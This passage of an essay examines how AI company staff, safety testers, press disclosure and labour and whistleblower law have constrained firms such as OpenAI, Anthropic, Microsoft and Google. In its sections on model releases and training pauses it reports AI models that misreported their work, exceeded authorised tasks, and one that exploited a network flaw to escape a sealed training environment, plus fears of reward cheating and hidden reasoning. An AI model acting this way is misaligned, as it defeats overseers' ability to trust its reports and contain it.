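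Formal authority also depends on how clear the tests are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it concluded that the model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. A manager can more easily justify overriding a conclusion that depends on judgment than one based on a clear number, because they can say they weighed the same evidence differently.

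### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

The testers had an official role but didn't set the schedule. A tester who has only a week may run out of time before she finds anything alarming, and then the chief executive has no bad result to overrule. Anthropic once handled a similar conflict differently, finishing a set of tests three days after its own deadline because its staff wanted to improve them. It later extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which gave testers more time for each round but also let the company go longer between checks.

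In September 2026 test results did stop a launch. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* added that the model would use external tools when this was unsafe.

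Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, which is useful in a system meant to work alone. But such persistence, Jain said, may also make a system more inclined to push past its limits.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. If they had missed it or kept quiet, OpenAI would presumably have released the model in October, so their work constrained the company.

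The case is much weaker evidence that staff can make managers act against their wishes. No report describes executives who wanted to release Astra and gave way to the testers. Jain runs the department responsible for safety and presented the decision as the company applying its own standard. The company also had good commercial reasons for the decision, because customers can't safely leave an AI agent to work alone if it misreports what it has done. OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident three days earlier, too, which made it a bad time to release a model known for exceeding its instructions.

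Most likely, the testers supplied the facts and management applied a standard it already accepted. Better evidence of the testers' power would be a case in which the advisory group recommended against a release, the chief executive wanted it anyway, and the company withheld the model. OpenAI's formal rules would allow him to release it, so the outcome would depend on what the directors did and whether staff were also willing to protest.

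### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also stopped training some models in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, along with many Astra and cybersecurity projects that didn't yet meet a tougher security standard.

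OpenAI said the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Its existing rules partly support this, since they require safeguards before release for a High model and also during development for a Critical one. Once staff had concluded that Astra might be Critical, the framework gave them a reason to stop work, which it wouldn't have done for a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level.

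The second pause followed an accident on 20 September. A research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) was supposed to have no internet access, but it exploited a flaw in the system that translates web addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. ITHome reported that the training stop lasted 11 days.

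The accounts in Axios, Mint and ITHome attribute these pauses to the incidents and to the models' growing abilities, and none attributes them to staff pressure. Employees may have argued for a pause in private, but the known facts can be explained without that, since managers had just learned that a model could get out of a training environment they had believed was sealed.

The September incident does show the value of a different kind of assigned authority, the power to stop a run in an emergency. OpenAI has since built a system called the Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Whoever can give that order has real power for a few hours, but under OpenAI's rules, management makes the much bigger decision to keep the company's best models switched off for 11 days.

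### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it agreed to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety measures they required. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying the policy "implicitly requires" such a pause. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the unconditional promise, so Anthropic could continue training if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

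Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development. The argument about marginal risk supports that choice, because a company that stops alone while rivals continue may reduce the danger very little and lose its influence over how others build AI. But every company can make this argument about the others, and then none of them stops.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Pausing had previously been an obligation, and the change matters a great deal to people with assigned authority. A tester who found that a model needed safeguards the company didn't have could once point to a rule, but now she may have to persuade managers that pausing is wise, even if a competitor is about to overtake them.

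No staff petition against the change has become public. Some employees probably agreed with it. The timing may also have discouraged protest. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, so staff who disliked the change had a strong reason to support their leaders that week.

Anthropic did use its freedom to pause later that year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)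 reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders can't check any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. The criticism is fair, but the delay was probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could have caused legal trouble. Moving 100 skilled people away from making models more capable is also a significant sacrifice.

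### Protest over the pace of development

Staff without authority over releases have protested too. In July 2026, AI company employees backed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for government action. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Appealing to government makes sense if rival companies face the same coordination problem over releases as over military contracts, because a law could slow them all at once. But the statement is a poor test of staff power, because management agreed with it. Neither company had to withhold a model to endorse it, and an employer can keep releasing models until the government acts on such a request.

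The signatories may still have made it easier for executives to speak out. In September Amodei published an essay with a very similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November essay as its second part. By then Amodei wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI cited its September pause as evidence that it would put safety first even if that somewhat weakened its competitive position. But it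 is just as possible that the executives endorsed the July statement because they already held these views.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took the more costly step of resigning in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that he influenced Anthropic. Amodei's first essay appeared within days, and Anthropic decided on its training delay some time that autumn, but no public evidence connects either to Coxon.

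Many of his colleagues seem to have shared some of his fears. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that more than two dozen sources had described a widening gap between the power of the companies' models and people's ability to control them. The concerns included models learning to cheat on the tests they are rewarded for passing and increasingly hiding their reasoning. A researcher quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* expected models much smarter than people to deceive them successfully. Some employees also feared that executives would put commercial growth first.

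Amodei announced the delay six days after this report, but the leaks did not force his decision, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus almost a month before Mills published. The same worries could have reached him earlier through ordinary conversations, and some of them may have come from the people whose job was to test the next model. In that case, assigned authority and informal argument would have worked together, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell them apart.

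### Why a release is harder to stop than a military contract

The Maven petition asked Google to give up one contract, but employees who worry about a powerful model don't agree on what the company should do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees in the November report thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training. They also debated whether to keep future models inside the company. That might protect the public from misuse, but staff would still use the models for their work, and an Anthropic spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees who want a model deleted would struggle to write a petition with those who want a limited release.

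Frequent releases also make protest harder. Google's staff had months to organise against Maven, but Anthropic released new models in both September and November of 2026. Few employees can threaten to resign every two months, and managers will worry less about a threat if an earlier one came to nothing. Testers don't have this problem, because the company expects them to examine every model.

The financial stakes also differ, because Google could do without Maven, whereas AI companies keep their customers by releasing new models. Suppose a new model would bring a company an extra $200 million a month, so a six-week delay would cost it $300 million. Suppose also that the company has ten researchers who are very hard to replace. Five of them would each be 20 percentage points more likely to leave if it released the model on schedule. Three others would each be 20 points more likely to leave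 if it delayed, because they want to see their work used or fear falling behind. Each departure would cost the company $50 million.

Expected departures therefore cost the company $50 million if it releases on schedule and $30 million if it delays. The $20 million difference is much less than the $300 million it would lose by waiting, so protest alone doesn't delay the model. If all ten researchers wanted the delay, the expected loss from releasing would rise to $100 million, still less than the loss from waiting.

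Suppose a tester finds a fault that gives the model a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $5 billion, and fixing it would take six weeks. The expected loss from releasing on schedule rises by $500 million, so delay becomes the better choice even if no employee would resign over the release. The tester has changed the decision by giving management new information. She could also report a fault that would harm the public but cost the company little, but the $300 million cost of delay would then count against her.

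## Taking the dispute outside: disclosure, dismissal and legal protection

A tester may fail to persuade managers to delay a release over a fault that would harm the public but cost the company little. If she takes it to a regulator or a newspaper, the fault can become expensive for the company. Disclosure here means giving outsiders information that a company has kept private.

A petition worries managers only if they fear what the signatories will do next. Disclosure brings in outsiders with powers of their own. Customers can cancel, regulators can demand documents, and courts can order a company to stop. Managers can't end that pressure by replacing or persuading the employee who made the disclosure. She can't end it either, so disclosure is a poor bargaining tool. Once a newspaper has printed the documents, she has nothing left to offer in return for a concession.

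### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells its Azure cloud computing service to the Israeli military. Employees who opposed this formed No Azure for Apartheid, which wanted the company to end all its contracts with Israel's government and armed forces. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Azure and helped to start the group, organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024 for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He says the company dismissed him by telephone the next day (*AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, In These Times).

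By May 2025 Microsoft had carried out a review in response to the complaints. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft for better checks on customers. They held shares worth $80 million, less than 0.003% of the company's value of over $3 trillion.

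On 6 August the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It found that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters had a cache of leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known about the stored calls.

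Nine days later the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protesters then set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The Times of Israel reported in *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* that Microsoft had fired four employees who took part in the protests, two of them by voicemail. The company said they had seriously breached its policies.

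In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The reviewers had found support for parts of the Guardian's report in Microsoft's own business records, without opening the customer's files.

### Whether the staff or the press moved Microsoft

The timing suggests that the press influenced Microsoft more than the staff campaign did. The campaign had been growing since early 2024, and the review it helped to bring about cleared the company. Microsoft withdrew the services seven weeks after the article. Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its outside sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. His account is useful because he was close to the decision, but he may have preferred to credit a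 newspaper over people who had just occupied his office.

The encampment and the sit-in can't have caused the second review, which had already begun, but they may have influenced what Microsoft did with the findings. A technician who resigned from one of its Italian data centres in June 2026 claimed that the August protest had contributed to the cut-off, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email*. He offered no inside evidence of how the decision was made.

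Someone gave the Guardian internal documents, and if that person worked at Microsoft, one employee may have constrained the company more than the whole public campaign did. Outsiders can't measure this influence because nobody has publicly identified the source. Some of the most damaging testimony came from Israeli intelligence officers, whom Microsoft's employees did not control.

The investigation worked partly because Microsoft's terms of service already banned mass surveillance of civilians. The review in May had examined whether the technology harmed people, which is very hard to establish without seeing the customer's data. The August report alleged a specific breach of an existing rule, so executives could act on it without accepting the protesters' view of the war. They also didn't have to give up much money. Internal documents from 2023 had forecast hundreds of millions of dollars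 from Unit 8200 over five years. Even $500 million would average only $100 million a year, compared with Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025.

Disclosure also exposed the company to regulators. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleged in a complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft's processing of the recordings had facilitated war crimes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. For Microsoft, that would be about $11 billion, many times what it expected to earn from the unit. Israeli officials had anticipated this kind of risk in a 2022 Justice Ministry opinion, described by +972 Magazine, which warned that French and German laws on human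 rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

The practical effect on surveillance was probably small. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Guardian's account as republished by the Irish Examiner. Amazon did not comment. If the transfer went ahead, the work moved to another company, as it did when Palantir took over Project Maven.

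Microsoft also kept most of its relationship with the Israeli military. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists the software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, that it still provides to the defence ministry. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that in December 2025 shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess how well the company checks for human rights abuses. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

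Microsoft did promise closer checks before signing national security contracts, and it created a channel through which any employee can anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology. The head of its Israeli business and several other managers left. In Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech*, No Azure for Apartheid claimed some of the credit for the head's departure but complained that Microsoft was making a few individuals take the blame.

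Employees had also helped the customer. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry looked at staff in Tel Aviv who felt torn between the company and the Israeli military after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were its reservists. Executives worried that some of the Israeli staff had not told headquarters everything they knew. Strong convictions among employees can therefore make a company less able to enforce its own limits when those convictions lead employees to side with the customer.

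### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who has resigned can speak without fear of dismissal, so a company that wants her silence needs other leverage. OpenAI used vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused could lose that equity.

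Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had left OpenAI that April after losing confidence in its leaders, had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much to keep a right they might never use. Those who signed could still resign in protest, but they couldn't tell the public why.

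Within a week of the article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and bore Altman's signature. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity.

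This is one of the clearest cases of disclosure changing a company's decision. OpenAI had used the agreements for years, but it abandoned the threat within days of their becoming public. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team, resigned the same week, which made silence about the company look more sinister. But OpenAI was responding directly to Piper's report, and it could make the concession without changing any product.

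On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Four of them still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that stops people criticising the company over risks from AI;
- to set up an anonymous way to report such risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
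- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. The fourth commitment would be the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide whether the other channels have failed, and an employee and her manager will often disagree about that.

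### Former staff and OpenAI's restructuring

The value of releasing former employees from limits on what they could say became clear in April 2025, when 12 of them, including Kokotajlo, asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. They argued that this control was essential to the mission and that managers had used it to recruit people.

The open letter former staff signed later that month was addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State attorneys general oversee charities and can sue to stop them from giving up assets held for their charitable purposes. OpenAI was based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so either official could have delayed the restructuring in court.

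On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with both attorneys general's offices. The former employees may have strengthened those officials' case, but Delaware's attorney general had already told the court in Musk's lawsuit in December 2024, more than three months before the brief, that she was reviewing the plan. Musk's lawsuit and the objections of other charities also added pressure. The former employees therefore probably contributed to the decision without being necessary to it.

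The reversal preserved only part of what they had defended. The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors, who must still put the mission first on safety and security. Before the reorganisation, the mission came first in everything the company did. OpenAI had also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised any profit above the caps to the nonprofit. The new company has ordinary shares without caps, so the nonprofit now benefits from extraordinary profits mainly through its stake of about a quarter of the equity, and employees and investors have more to gain from rapid growth than before.

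### Dismissal, and less to disclose

Companies can also deter disclosure before people leave. On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021. Under the contract, Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days.

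The protesters' group put the total number of dismissals at about 50. Claims Journal gives the same figure but includes people whom Google had put on leave. Its report covers the workers' complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the American agency that enforces most private-sector labour law. Google confirmed further dismissals after the first 28, though HR NEWS found no confirmation of the exact number. The company said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting its offices. Some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had not entered the offices, and several said they had been only tangentially involved.

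The firings removed organisers from the company and warned everyone else, but they also publicised the Nimbus contract. Sofia Liguori, who later organised colleagues at DeepMind, told an interviewer that she first heard of Nimbus because of the firings.

Nimbus has survived the protests, and an investigation like the one into Unit 8200 might do less to change it. According to HR NEWS, Google's usual terms of service don't apply to Nimbus. The two sides agreed on special terms, which the Israeli government has kept confidential. Before Google bid, one of its lawyers warned that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Reporters later found that Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products. If so, an employee who revealed a disturbing use might embarrass Google without showing that Israel had broken any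 rule.

Employers can limit what staff learn. In 2019 Google told employees not to disrupt the workday with political debates, and it has since closed many of the mailing lists through which staff learned about Maven. TRT World's *Microsoft workers stage protest at headquarters over Israel military contracts* reported that Microsoft employees complained the company had restricted internal use of words such as "Gaza" and "genocide". Such limits make it harder for employees with separate pieces of information to find one another.

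Employees can learn much less about classified work. Only people with a security clearance and a reason to see the details can know them, and those who object most strongly to military work are unlikely to apply for a clearance. Under some arrangements, the company can't see how its model is used either. An engineer who built the model might therefore know less about what an army does with it than a journalist with sources in that army. Microsoft was in roughly this position in August 2025.

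### American labour law

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* lists examples such as petitioning for better hours, jointly refusing to work in unsafe conditions, and talking to the media about problems at work. A single employee is also protected if she acts for others or tries to get them to act. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* reprints a 1962 case in which the Supreme Court agreed with the NLRB that an employer broke the law by firing workers who had protested about an unheated machine shop.

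The National Labor Relations Act is poorly suited to protecting employees who object to a customer. To be protected, employees must be seeking to improve their lot as workers. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include political campaigns, but that some causes are too remote from their jobs. Employees can also lose protection if they publicly disparage the company's products without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. An engineer who publicly calls her employer's AI model a weapon could lose protection for this reason.

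The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024) reports that the dismissed Nimbus protesters argued they had been discussing their working conditions, which included building software that Google sells to governments such as Israel's. The argument is reasonable, since few things affect a job more than the purpose of the work. But if accepted in full, it could make nearly any objection to a company's business a labour matter. No decision on the complaint has been reported. The occupation was another problem for the workers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer could dismiss strikers who had seized its buildings.

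In an earlier dispute at Google, the NLRB seemed reluctant to take up this kind of case. Google had dismissed several activists in 2019, including some who campaigned against selling cloud services to the border agency. When NLRB officials issued a complaint in 2020, they included two dismissed workers but left out three who had protested against Google's work with the agency, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. The omission was not a ruling against the three, but they had to look elsewhere for help at that stage.

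The law also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to direct, hire or discipline others. Many of the senior AI researchers who would be hardest to replace lead teams, so the law may not protect the employees with the most bargaining power. It can also be very slow. SpaceX fired eight engineers after an open letter criticising Elon Musk in 2022. Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026) reports that the NLRB issued a complaint but dropped the case two years later, in February 2026, when it decided that another agency had jurisdiction. Even workers who win usually get back only their jobs and lost pay.

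### Whistleblower law for AI

Whistleblower laws protect an employee acting alone, but only if she reports certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those developers may not punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

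The act's definitions greatly narrow this protection. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. The definition expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

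SB 53 partly meets one of the "Right to Warn" demands. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on their reports, and pass reports to directors and officers at least every quarter. An employee can also report a company's false claims about following its own safety framework as a violation, even if nobody has been hurt. The law doesn't protect employees who publish their concerns.

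Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The act would protect ordinary employees and contractors, as well as safety staff, when they report security weaknesses, violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill would protect only reports to managers, regulators or Congress, so it wouldn't cover a leak to a newspaper. The Senate version went to committee, and neither chamber is known to have passed the bill.

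The European Union's Whistleblower Directive gives more protection to people who go to the press. It covers reports of breaches of certain EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. Someone who goes to the press is protected if she first reported the breach to the authorities and they took no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. She can go to the press directly if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would fail to protect her from retaliation or to deal with the breach.

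The directive offers little protection, though, to employees who report military uses. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these uses would not normally breach it. The directive also leaves the protection of classified information to national and other EU law. The directive could still help an employee who finds that the maker of a general-purpose model has broken the act's rules for the civilian market, even if an army uses the same model.

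### An engineer's objection, step by step

Suppose an engineer in California works for an AI company that supplies the Pentagon. She manages nobody and doesn't work on safety. She learns from an unclassified internal document that officers use the company's model to rank possible targets and that a person approves every strike. The use is lawful and the contract permits it, but she wants the company to stop.

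She first writes a petition, which 200 colleagues sign. They are acting together, but a demand to end the contract is about the customer's conduct, so the company might be able to dismiss her for it. She would have a stronger legal case if the petition also asked that staff be allowed to move off military projects without losing pay or promotion, because that demand is about her own job. It wouldn't necessarily protect everything else in the petition, and a company that wanted to dismiss her might claim another reason.

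Suppose a company keeps a contract for targeting software and an engineer refuses to work on it. If she refuses alone and only for reasons of conscience, labour law probably doesn't protect her. Ten engineers who refuse together may not be protected either if they continue with their other tasks, because the National Labor Relations Board has generally declined to protect partial strikes, in which employees do only some parts of their jobs. A complete walkout over their own working conditions would be better protected, although the company could hire permanent replacements. California protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but her assignment is legal. The nine Google engineers who refused to build a security feature in 2018 were in much the same position, and relied mainly on their value to the company.

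She finally gives the document to a journalist. Her right to discuss working conditions with the press probably doesn't extend to a confidential document about a customer's use of the product. The company can dismiss her, and may sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. SB 53 wouldn't protect her even if she had sent the document to the attorney general instead, because she isn't a covered employee and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity. If the document had been classified, she could have gone to prison.

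Her position would improve if the document showed that the Pentagon was using the model illegally, for example to monitor Americans without the required authority. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell the Pentagon's inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about violations of law related to a contract. Different rules apply to work for intelligence agencies. California law also protects employees who report illegal conduct to a government agency. Neither law would protect her if she gave the same document to the journalist.

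## Arguments that committed staff will not, or should not, hold a veto

Better legal protection would make it safer for an engineer to object to military work, but it wouldn't settle whether she would object or whether her objection ought to stop the company. Sceptics of a staff veto, meaning a power to stop a decision outright, have four arguments. Committed employees may accept decisions they dislike because they are loyal, or keep quiet to save their influence for something more important. If they do stop their company, another supplier may do the same work. Even if they could prevent a military use altogether, an elected government may have a better right to decide. The first three arguments concern whether staff will act and what they would achieve, while the last is mainly about what they ought to be allowed to do.

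### Loyalty to the company

1. The mission has a better chance if this company succeeds than if its rivals do.
2. A public fight or a wave of resignations would set the company back.
3. An employee who believes both of these things will put up with decisions she dislikes.

People who believe in a mission but not in their employer can move to another company, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. But a researcher who already works at the company she trusts most has nowhere better to go, so loyalty may keep people quietest at the companies with the best reputations.

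An objection raised privately does the company almost no harm and may save it from a mistake. But managers can ignore it, and loyalty matters most when the employee must then choose between making trouble and giving in.

Employees can also lose their loyalty to a company. Sofia Liguori told Biddle that DeepMind had been a "dream company" to her, but she wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed its technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Without that belief, she had little reason to protect the company. The colleagues who stayed silent may have been frightened rather than loyal, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had strict policies against retaliation.

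Loyalty is most likely to harm the mission when staff compare the company only with its rivals. Suppose an employee rates her company 8 out of 10 for caution and its nearest rival 4. The company then makes three decisions that each lower its score by a point. At 5 it is still more careful than the rival, so she stays. If the rival gets worse too, she may never leave. She could avoid this by choosing a minimum score in advance, say 6, and leaving if the company fell below it, whatever its rivals did.

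In *Career Update*, the security researcher Carlini gave a related reason for joining Anthropic, which was that he could leave after two months if everything turned out to be terrible. Leaving is probably easier after two months than in the fourth year, when a researcher may have close friends at the company and a lot of its stock.

A loyal employee may still be right to stay quiet. If her company is much safer than its rivals, a fight over a minor contract could do more harm than the contract. But she needs good evidence that the company is safer, because managers benefit when staff think it is indispensable.

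### Saving influence for a more important moment

An employee may disagree with a decision and still think this is the wrong time to fight it. Her reasoning depends on four claims:

1. Influence is limited, and opposing a decision uses some of it up.
2. A more important decision will come later.
3. She will still have influence when it comes.
4. She will then use it.

James Thomson, who worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw colleagues reason this way about the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he called it the "effectiveness" trap. Officials gave way on one issue to stay effective on later ones, and some of the most senior stayed silent to keep their access to power.

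Alex Turner, who campaigned against Google's Pentagon contract, answers the same defence in an appendix to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He accepts that saving political capital can explain why someone avoids a public statement that would use it up, but he doesn't think it explains refusing private help that would use none. His main example is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. By his account, its leaders announced a poll of members on whether to support Anthropic but never held it. He then asked for private introductions to decision-makers at Google and got no reply. The association had little time before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, but Google didn't sign its contract for another two months.

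Private help is rarely free of risk, since a person who makes an introduction also vouches for someone. But Turner is right that it is much less risky than a public fight. He also agrees that nobody has to speak out on every issue. He expects more from people who made a specific promise, such as the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. He thinks they should keep it, explain why staying is consistent with it, or say they no longer stand by it.

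Influence can also shrink when people don't use it. Turner argues that if someone signs a pledge and then stays after the company crosses the line, managers learn that she won't act and take her next threat less seriously. But they would also soon stop listening to a senior researcher who threatened to resign over every contract.

An employee who mainly worries about losing control of a future AI system could reasonably care more about its release than about a contract that rival companies have already signed. Turner replies that Google's Gemini project may never face a clearer red line than the Pentagon deal. An employee who can't describe the moment she is waiting for could use the same reasoning to keep quiet for her whole career.

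A committed employee may also lose her influence before she uses it. When Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, staff wondered whether he would keep real influence over its direction, Fortune reported. Jeff Dean left Google at the same time to start a company, although Sundar Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, according to a news report quoted in Turner's essay. Google evidently still valued Dean highly, so he may have left with much of his bargaining power unused.

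Even people who keep their influence may never use it effectively. Thomson describes how the White House made dissenters feel at home. George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. Colleagues regularly invited him to object, felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, and went on escalating the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The White House also had doubters answer the war's critics, because the doubters were good at reassuring them. An AI company could use a respected safety researcher in much the same way. But Thomson concedes that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

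An invented example shows how much depends on keeping influence and being willing to use it. A researcher has a 30% chance of changing today's decision, whose importance she rates at 10. A later decision, rated at 50, may also come, and she would again have a 30% chance of changing it. But there is only a 50% chance that it comes, a 50% chance that she still has influence, and a 50% chance that she brings herself to act.

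- Acting now: 0.3 × 10 = 3
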